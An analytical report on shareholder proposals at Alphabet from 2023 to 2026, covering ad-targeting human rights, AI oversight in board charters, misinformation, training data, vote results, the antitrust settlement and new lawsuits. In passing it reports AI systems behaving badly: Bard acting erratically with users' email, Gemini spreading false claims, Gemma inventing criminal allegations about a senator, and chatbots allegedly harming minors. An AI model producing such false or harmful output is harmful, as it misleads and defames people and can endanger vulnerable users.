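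### The board's reply and the filers' rebuttal

The board's most specific defence was Google's advertising policy. In the United States and Canada, Google bars employers, landlords and lenders from targeting or excluding people by gender, age, parental status, marital status or postcode. It worked on these rules with the US housing department, and in 2024 it extended them to consumer finance. Google also bars advertisers worldwide from personalising ads by race, religion, sexual orientation or disability, among other categories.

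SHARE replied with evidence that the rules sometimes failed. In February 2025, Wired reported that a Google advertising platform offered companies lists of people thought to have chronic illnesses or money problems, categories that Google's policies appeared to ban. The Financial Times had reported in 2024 that Google targeted ads at YouTube users aged 13 to 17, against its own policy. Google investigated, and the campaign was cancelled. These cases support the filers' claim that a written policy is not enough, but they involve audiences that companies chose. The filers could have used Sweeney's study to make a stronger objection, that a rule about what advertisers may request doesn't stop a delivery system from producing a skewed audience by itself.

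In 2023, the board responded to privacy concerns by citing Privacy Sandbox, Google's project to replace third-party cookies. It said that the project's Topics API would exclude sensitive subjects such as health, race and sexuality. It also cited legally binding commitments to the UK competition authority as reassurance, though these were mainly about competition. The filers answered that Google had repeatedly delayed the end of cookies and had not said whether it would review the new system's effects on human rights. Excluding sensitive topics would reduce one risk, but a system can still infer a person's race or health from seemingly harmless interests.

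The board also said that its audit committee was responsible for human rights and that a central Human Rights Program advised product teams, carried out due diligence and consulted outside experts. The filers wanted to know how this applied to advertising. The board's replies in 2023 and 2024 do not mention a human rights impact assessment of the ad system. The board could have cited the risk assessments that Alphabet produces under the Digital Services Act, as it did in 2024 when opposing a separate proposal on AI and misinformation. Those assessments might have met part of the request, at least for users in Europe.

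On AI, the board cited Google's promise not to build technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". This does not address the concern about ad delivery, where discrimination would be a side effect rather than the purpose. SHARE also noted that in February 2025 Google had removed a pledge to avoid technologies likely to cause overall harm from its AI Principles. The board's 2025 reply instead referred to human oversight, due diligence and feedback, but SHARE thought it gave too little detail for shareholders to judge whether these measures worked.

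### The votes

Juana Lee of SHARE reports in Proxy Preview's *Alphabet's AI-Driven Target Ads Pose Human Rights Risks* (2025) that ISS and Glass Lewis both recommended a vote for the proposal in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Glass Lewis again recommended a vote for it but opposed the proposal on conflict areas. The table combines the results Alphabet published for 2023 with those it filed for 2024 and 2025.

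| Year | For | Against | Abstain | Support as voted | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,281,438,520 | 10,380,637,459 | 169,709,457 | 17.8% | 55–58% |
| 2024 | 2,342,253,100 | 10,275,882,466 | 34,320,709 | 18.5% | 59% |
| 2025 | 1,783,649,389 | 10,696,123,222 | 35,842,411 | 14.3% | 43–46% |

The 2023 range uses the same method as the estimate for algorithm disclosure. The two ends of the 2025 range use the Class B share counts from 2024 and 2026.

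The filers gave lower figures for the first two votes. Proxy Preview's article refers to "nearly 50% support from independent shareholders", and SHARE's letter gives 47.30% for 2023 and 48.1% for 2024. The letter does not show the calculation, but if the 2,342,253,100 votes in favour in 2024 were 48.1% of the total, that total was about 4.87 billion. The filers must therefore have subtracted about 7.78 billion votes, some 90% of the votes attached to Class B shares. Directors and officers held a similar proportion of the class in 2026, so the filers probably excluded only insiders' votes and kept those of other Class B holders. The choice of which holders to exclude can change the result considerably. In Access Now's figures for the 2022 data centre proposal, support was 48.97% without executives' votes and 57.60% when one more large holder was also excluded.

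"Nearly 50%" is therefore a fair description of support among shareholders outside the company's leadership. But SHARE's letter and Schelde's speech describe it as support from Class A shareholders, which is a different group. In 2024 shareholders cast 8,675,994,919 votes against equal voting, almost exactly the 8,669,944,110 votes that all Class B shares carried. This suggests nearly every Class B holder voted that year. If they all opposed the advertising proposal too, 59% of Class A votes supported it, and the filers understated their result. If the Class B holders outside the leadership all supported it, the Class A figure was about 37%. This second scenario seems unlikely, but it is consistent with Alphabet's totals.

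The proposal received 24% fewer votes in 2025 than in 2024, even though the number of filers had grown from three to eleven, with new ones from Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands. Investors may have become less willing to back social proposals at Alphabet in general, not just those on targeted advertising. Votes for a report on children's online safety fell by 35% over the same period, while votes for equal voting fell by only 3%.

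### After the third vote

The 2025 result gave Alphabet grounds to exclude a similar proposal in 2026. The resubmission rule does not count abstentions. On that basis, the proposal won 18.56% in 2024, above the 15% it needed after two votes. In 2025, at the third vote in five years, it won 14.29% and needed 25%, a threshold well above its best result.

In 2026 SHARE instead asked for the audit committee's charter to cover AI and its risks to human rights, as set out in ICCR's *Shareholder Proposal Number 12 Regarding Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) Board Oversight* (2026). The threshold is a plausible reason for the change, but the timing alone does not prove it. Alphabet had also declined to commission the assessment after three votes, and in 2025 the board had removed human rights from the charter, which gave investors a new reason to focus on that document.

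## Proposals on board oversight of AI and AI disclosure, 2023 to 2026

SHARE's 2026 request to change the audit committee's charter followed two earlier attempts by investors to change how that committee worked. Between 2024 and 2026, shareholders also voted on requests for reports about AI-generated misinformation, the data used to train AI, and the risk that governments misuse Google's cloud services.

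### The first proposals, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 a proposal listed by ICCR (2023) asked for an independent assessment of Alphabet's audit committee, which had been responsible for human rights since 2020. The filers doubted that the committee could properly oversee privacy, online content and AI on top of its other duties. They cited a $391.5 million settlement with 40 state attorneys general over location tracking, and said Google had forced out researchers who raised concerns about AI. The assessment would cover risks to public well-being "above and beyond legal compliance" and might recommend training for directors, more frequent meetings or a separate committee. The proposal won 8.40% of the vote.

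A year later Trillium's global equity fund filed a more specific proposal, with co-filers including the Benedictine Sisters of Baltimore and the Benedictine Sisters of Mount St. Scholastica. The proposal, printed in Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024), would have added AI to the "purpose" section of the committee's charter and made the committee responsible for ensuring that management fully carried out Google's AI Principles. The filers thought commercial pressure was eroding those principles. They mostly cited press coverage, including a New York Times columnist's account of the chatbot Bard behaving erratically when Google connected it to users' email.

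The board replied that directors already discussed AI regularly in the audit committee and at full board meetings. It said the charter's broad categories covered AI and let the committee be "nimble and flexible". It added that whether the charter named a subject did not show how much time the committee spent on it. That is true, but it also means shareholders cannot tell from the charter whether the committee is overseeing AI.

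At the same meeting, Arjuna Capital, filing for the shareholder Stephen Schewel, requested an annual report on the risks that misinformation from generative AI posed to Alphabet and the public, and on how well the company's remedies worked. Arjuna pointed to that year's elections in the United States, India and Mexico. It also argued that US law, which has long protected internet companies from liability for what their users post, is unlikely to protect Alphabet for text that its own AI writes. In response, the board cited the company's testing and its teams for preventing election abuse.

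Arjuna's proposal for a report won 17.6% of the vote and Trillium's proposal for a charter change won 7.4%, according to the results Alphabet filed. By the usual estimate, about 56% of outside votes supported Arjuna's proposal and 23% supported Trillium's. Many investors evidently wanted more information about AI but were unwilling to tell the board how to organise its committees.

### Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

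Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, Google replaced the list with a more general commitment to develop AI responsibly and in line with the law, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026).

The board had used that list to argue against shareholder proposals. In its April 2024 reply to Arjuna, Alphabet cited the applications it would not pursue as one reason a report on misinformation was unnecessary. Alphabet removed the list ten months later. SHARE said shareholders could not tell whether the board had known about the change.

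### The antitrust settlement

The board's committees changed later in 2025 because of a lawsuit unrelated to human rights. Two public pension funds, from Detroit and Bucks County, had brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf. The funds alleged that Alphabet's directors and executives had failed for more than a decade to deal with antitrust risks in advertising, search and the Google Play app store.

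The two sides filed a settlement in May 2025. Alphabet agreed to move oversight of risk and compliance from the audit committee to a new board committee, and to create a committee of senior executives reporting to Pichai (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years.

The $500 million commitment is less impressive than it sounds because it is a minimum total, not an addition to existing spending, as Alphabet told the judge in *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025). The company could not say how much it would have spent anyway. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), filed by the pension funds' lawyers, puts the commitment at nearly four times what Alphabet had spent on regulatory readiness in the previous three years. That implies Alphabet had been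 spending a little over $40 million a year, compared with the average of $50 million a year that the settlement requires.

The new committee was a clearer gain, since Alphabet acknowledged that nothing like it existed before. Judge Rita Lin gave final approval of the settlement on 30 September 2025 but awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. Her court will keep jurisdiction over how Alphabet carries out the reforms (Bloomberg Government, *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms*, 2025), a means of enforcement that shareholder proposals don't give investors.

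### The old and new charters

On 22 October 2025, the day Lin entered the final judgment, the board adopted a charter for its new Risk and Compliance Committee and revised the charter of the audit committee, which is again called simply the Audit Committee. The table compares the old charter wording, as quoted in the 2023 proposal, with Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* and the charter on its *Risk and Compliance Committee* page.

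| | Audit and Compliance Committee, before October 2025 | Audit Committee, since October 2025 | Risk and Compliance Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks covered | Financial, operational, legal, regulatory, compliance and reputational | Financial matters; operations and infrastructure | Legal, policy, reputational and operational; compliance with the law |
| Names civil and human rights | Yes | No | No |
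| Names data privacy | Yes | No | No |
| Names competition | Yes | No | No |
| Names AI | No | No | No |

The board removed human rights from the list along with privacy, competition and sustainability, even though the lawsuit was about competition. The change matters more for human rights. Privacy and competition are heavily regulated, so the new committee still covers them through its duty to monitor compliance with the law. Under the UN Guiding Principles, however, a company's responsibility for human rights goes beyond obeying the law. The new committee is responsible for legal harm only if it also creates a legal, policy, reputational or operational risk for Alphabet.

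The split also brought in no new directors. The same three, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, sit on both committees, and Ferguson chairs both. Investors had complained in 2020 that the audit committee was too busy and lacked expertise in human rights. The split can at most give human rights more meeting time.

### SHARE's 2026 proposal

SHARE filed Proposal 12 for the Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada. In a press release, SHARE (2026) named Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension company PFA as co-filers. ICCR (2026) lists the proposal among that year's resolutions at Alphabet.

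The filers wanted the audit committee's charter to provide for formal oversight of how Alphabet develops and uses AI, and of AI risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would review significant matters in three areas and discuss them with the full board:

- Alphabet's AI strategies, policies and initiatives;
- risks from public policy and regulation on AI;
- how the company carries out its own AI policies.

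SHARE argued that the stakes were rising. Alphabet's capital expenditure, most of it on technical infrastructure, had grown from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. Google had agreed in 2026 to pay $68 million over claims that its voice assistant recorded private conversations. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI had also settled lawsuits alleging that chatbots harmed minors.

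#### The comparison with Microsoft and Meta

SHARE pointed out that Microsoft and Meta had each written AI oversight into a board committee's charter, with Microsoft's covering responsible AI and Meta's generative AI. SHARE also cited a Glass Lewis survey that found 63% of the 100 largest companies in the S&P index had assigned AI to a particular committee. Almost half of the US investors surveyed wanted such oversight set out in a charter or similar document.

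This evidence supports naming a committee more strongly than it supports choosing the audit committee. Microsoft gave the task to its committee on environmental, social and public policy matters, and Meta gave it to one on privacy and product compliance. Accenture, another of SHARE's examples, uses its audit committee. But Alphabet's board had just narrowed its audit committee's work to finance and infrastructure, so the new committee was arguably a better place for AI and human rights.

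#### The board's answer and SHARE's reply

The board said that all its directors oversaw AI, including human rights risks. The Risk and Compliance Committee dealt with AI-related risks "as needed", the Audit Committee with infrastructure, and the Compensation Committee with AI talent. Alphabet listed civil and human rights among the many kinds of risk that AI might affect. It also said that broad charters allowed committees to be "nimble and flexible", a phrase it had used against Trillium in 2024, when the charter still named human rights.

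SHARE accepted that the restructuring was meant to strengthen compliance. It objected that dividing oversight of AI among the full board and three committees, without mentioning AI in any charter, made accountability less clear. Shareholders had learned how oversight was divided only because a proposal had forced the board to reply. Alphabet's published reports on AI described the work of managers but did not explain when a problem would reach the directors.

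The charters support SHARE on this point. The Risk and Compliance Committee's charter excludes any risk that the full board or another committee oversees directly. If the full board directly oversees AI, as the board's reply states, it is unclear which AI risks are left for the committee. The argument about flexibility is also weak. Both charters let the committees take on unlisted subjects, so adding AI to a charter would not stop a committee from responding to something new.

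SHARE overstated one detail when it said in its proposal that the board had removed human rights from both committees' charters. The Risk and Compliance Committee was new, and its charter had never included human rights.

### Government use of Google's cloud and AI

Zevin's Proposal 11 was nominally about data privacy but dealt mainly with governments' use of Google's technology. Zevin asked for a public report on gaps in Alphabet's control of the data its services process, and on how those gaps could let overreaching governments use Google's products to surveil, censor or target people.

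The proposal's main example was Project Nimbus, Google's $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The filers said Google had accepted terms that limited its ability to restrict the government's use of the service, which appeared to conflict with Google's own rules for customers. Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) added other cases, including cloud services for US immigration enforcement and Google's expansion in Saudi Arabia. It also cited Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage, though its sources on Google's role date from 2017 and 2018.

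The board said that Google Cloud may not use customers' data for its own purposes, such as advertising, and has procedures for resisting excessive government requests for data. Google also publishes figures on those requests. This addresses concerns about governments that want data from Google, but the board did not explain what happens when a government is itself the customer. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google could see how such a customer used its tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse.

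The proposal was part of a wider campaign. More than 40 investors managing $1.15 trillion raised the same concerns with the board, and asked to meet management after the board opposed the proposal. Zevin Asset Management counted 34 co-filers with $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, about 0.05% of the company's market value, so the campaign needed support from much larger shareholders. Shortly before the vote, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, announced that it would back the proposal. Azzad, which had led the proposal on Dragonfly, also belonged to the coalition. Its spokesman argued that such contracts could deter talented recruits.

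JLens, an investor group affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, urged shareholders to vote against the proposal, saying it was meant to stigmatise Alphabet's business with one country, Israel. Zevin called this dishonest, since the request applied to every government and did not ask for an assessment of Nimbus. Zevin was right about the request, but Nimbus was the only government contract the proposal named, which made it easier for opponents to present the vote as being about Israel.

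### Misinformation and training data

Arjuna had asked Alphabet to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. In 2026, Vancity Investment Management took up the same subject in Proposal 13, asking for a third-party assessment of what more the company could do to reduce false information, with a summary for shareholders.

The filers cited tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information, which found that Google's Gemini chatbot spread false claims nearly 17% of the time and that the image generator Nano Banana Pro produced images supporting false claims every time it was told to. The second result measures how readily the tool produces false content on request, not how often it misleads ordinary users. The filers also cited a US senator's complaint that Google's Gemma model had invented criminal allegations about her. Google removed the model from one of its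 platforms after she complained.

The board replied that a company team had run more than 350 exercises in 2025 to provoke harmful output from Google's AI. It also cited SynthID, which puts an invisible watermark in AI-generated content. These measures are substantial, but Alphabet did not give the results of the exercises, so its reply did not show whether the measures were enough.

In Proposal 14, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, requested an annual report on the risks of improperly using data, such as personal information or copyrighted work, to develop AI. The board said that Google tracked the origin of its data and let website publishers opt out of AI training. The center's politics differ from those of ICCR's allies, but its request closely followed the wording of Arjuna's 2024 proposal. Both organizations asked about risks to Alphabet's "operations and finances,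 and to public welfare", what the company was doing about them, and how it measured success.

### The votes

The table lists the proposals on AI oversight, AI disclosure and data privacy. The estimates of outside support, including the range for 2023, use the same method as before.

| Year | Proposal | Lead filer | Support as voted | Estimated outside support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Review of the audit committee | – | 8.40% | 26–27% |
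| 2024 | AI in the audit committee's charter | Trillium | 7.4% | 23.5% |
| 2024 | AI misinformation | Arjuna | 17.6% | 55.8% |
| 2026 | 11: data privacy | Zevin | 6.01% | 18.5% |
| 2026 | 12: AI in the audit committee's charter | SHARE | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| 2026 | 13: AI misinformation | Vancity | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| 2026 | 14: data used in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.21% | 37.6% |

Proposal 12 did worst of the four in 2026, although its request would have cost Alphabet almost nothing. A general loss of support probably explains part of this. Between 2024 and 2026, estimated outside support roughly halved both for changing the charter and for action on misinformation, and the charter proposal had started from a much lower level. Some investors may also have thought that the new committee made another change unnecessary, or that the audit committee was the wrong place for AI. The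 totals are not enough to confirm either reason.

The conservative group's proposal won the most support of the four, with nearly the same share as in 2025. Investors who usually back ICCR's allies may have judged it on what it asked for rather than on who filed it. It may also have drawn votes from conservative shareholders who would not support the other three.

These results make it hard to bring the proposals back. SHARE's proposal received 3.73% of the vote, below the 5% needed after a first vote and the 15% needed if Alphabet treats it as the second on its subject in five years, after Trillium's. Alphabet therefore has grounds to exclude similar proposals for the next three years. Vancity's also falls short if Alphabet treats it as covering the same subject as Arjuna's. Zevin's passes the 5% test for a first vote, but would fail if Alphabet classed it with the 2025 proposal on conflict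 areas. The National Legal and Policy Center's proposal is also below its threshold, so Alphabet may be able to keep all four off the 2027 ballot.

### New lawsuits in autumn 2026

Filers can still submit proposals for the 2027 meeting, and in April Alphabet normally publishes those that reach the ballot. Other shareholders have taken similar complaints to court.

The Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System has brought a derivative suit in California over privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026). The pension system alleges that Alphabet's leaders ignored years of warnings about practices including Google's collection of private data from home wifi networks and its tracking of children on YouTube. The complaint puts the cost of actions by state attorneys general over location tracking and other privacy claims at more than $2 billion.

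On 11 November the shareholder Phil Rosen sued Pichai, Page, Brin and ten other Alphabet leaders over the data used to train Google's AI. According to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026), the complaint accuses them of building AI on pirated books, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors that the work was responsible. It also alleges that Alphabet overpaid for $169.6 billion of its own shares because the market did not know about the legal risks. No court has tested these claims, and Alphabet had not responded by late November.

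Rosen wants damages paid to Alphabet, the return of executives' pay, and court-ordered changes to how the board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. He singles out the duties of the audit committee in his complaint. Its three members also make up the Risk and Compliance Committee. The founders cannot vote down a lawsuit as they can a proposal. But Rosen has to prove that the directors broke the law or breached their duties to the company, while SHARE and Zevin only had to persuade other shareholders that oversight could be better.
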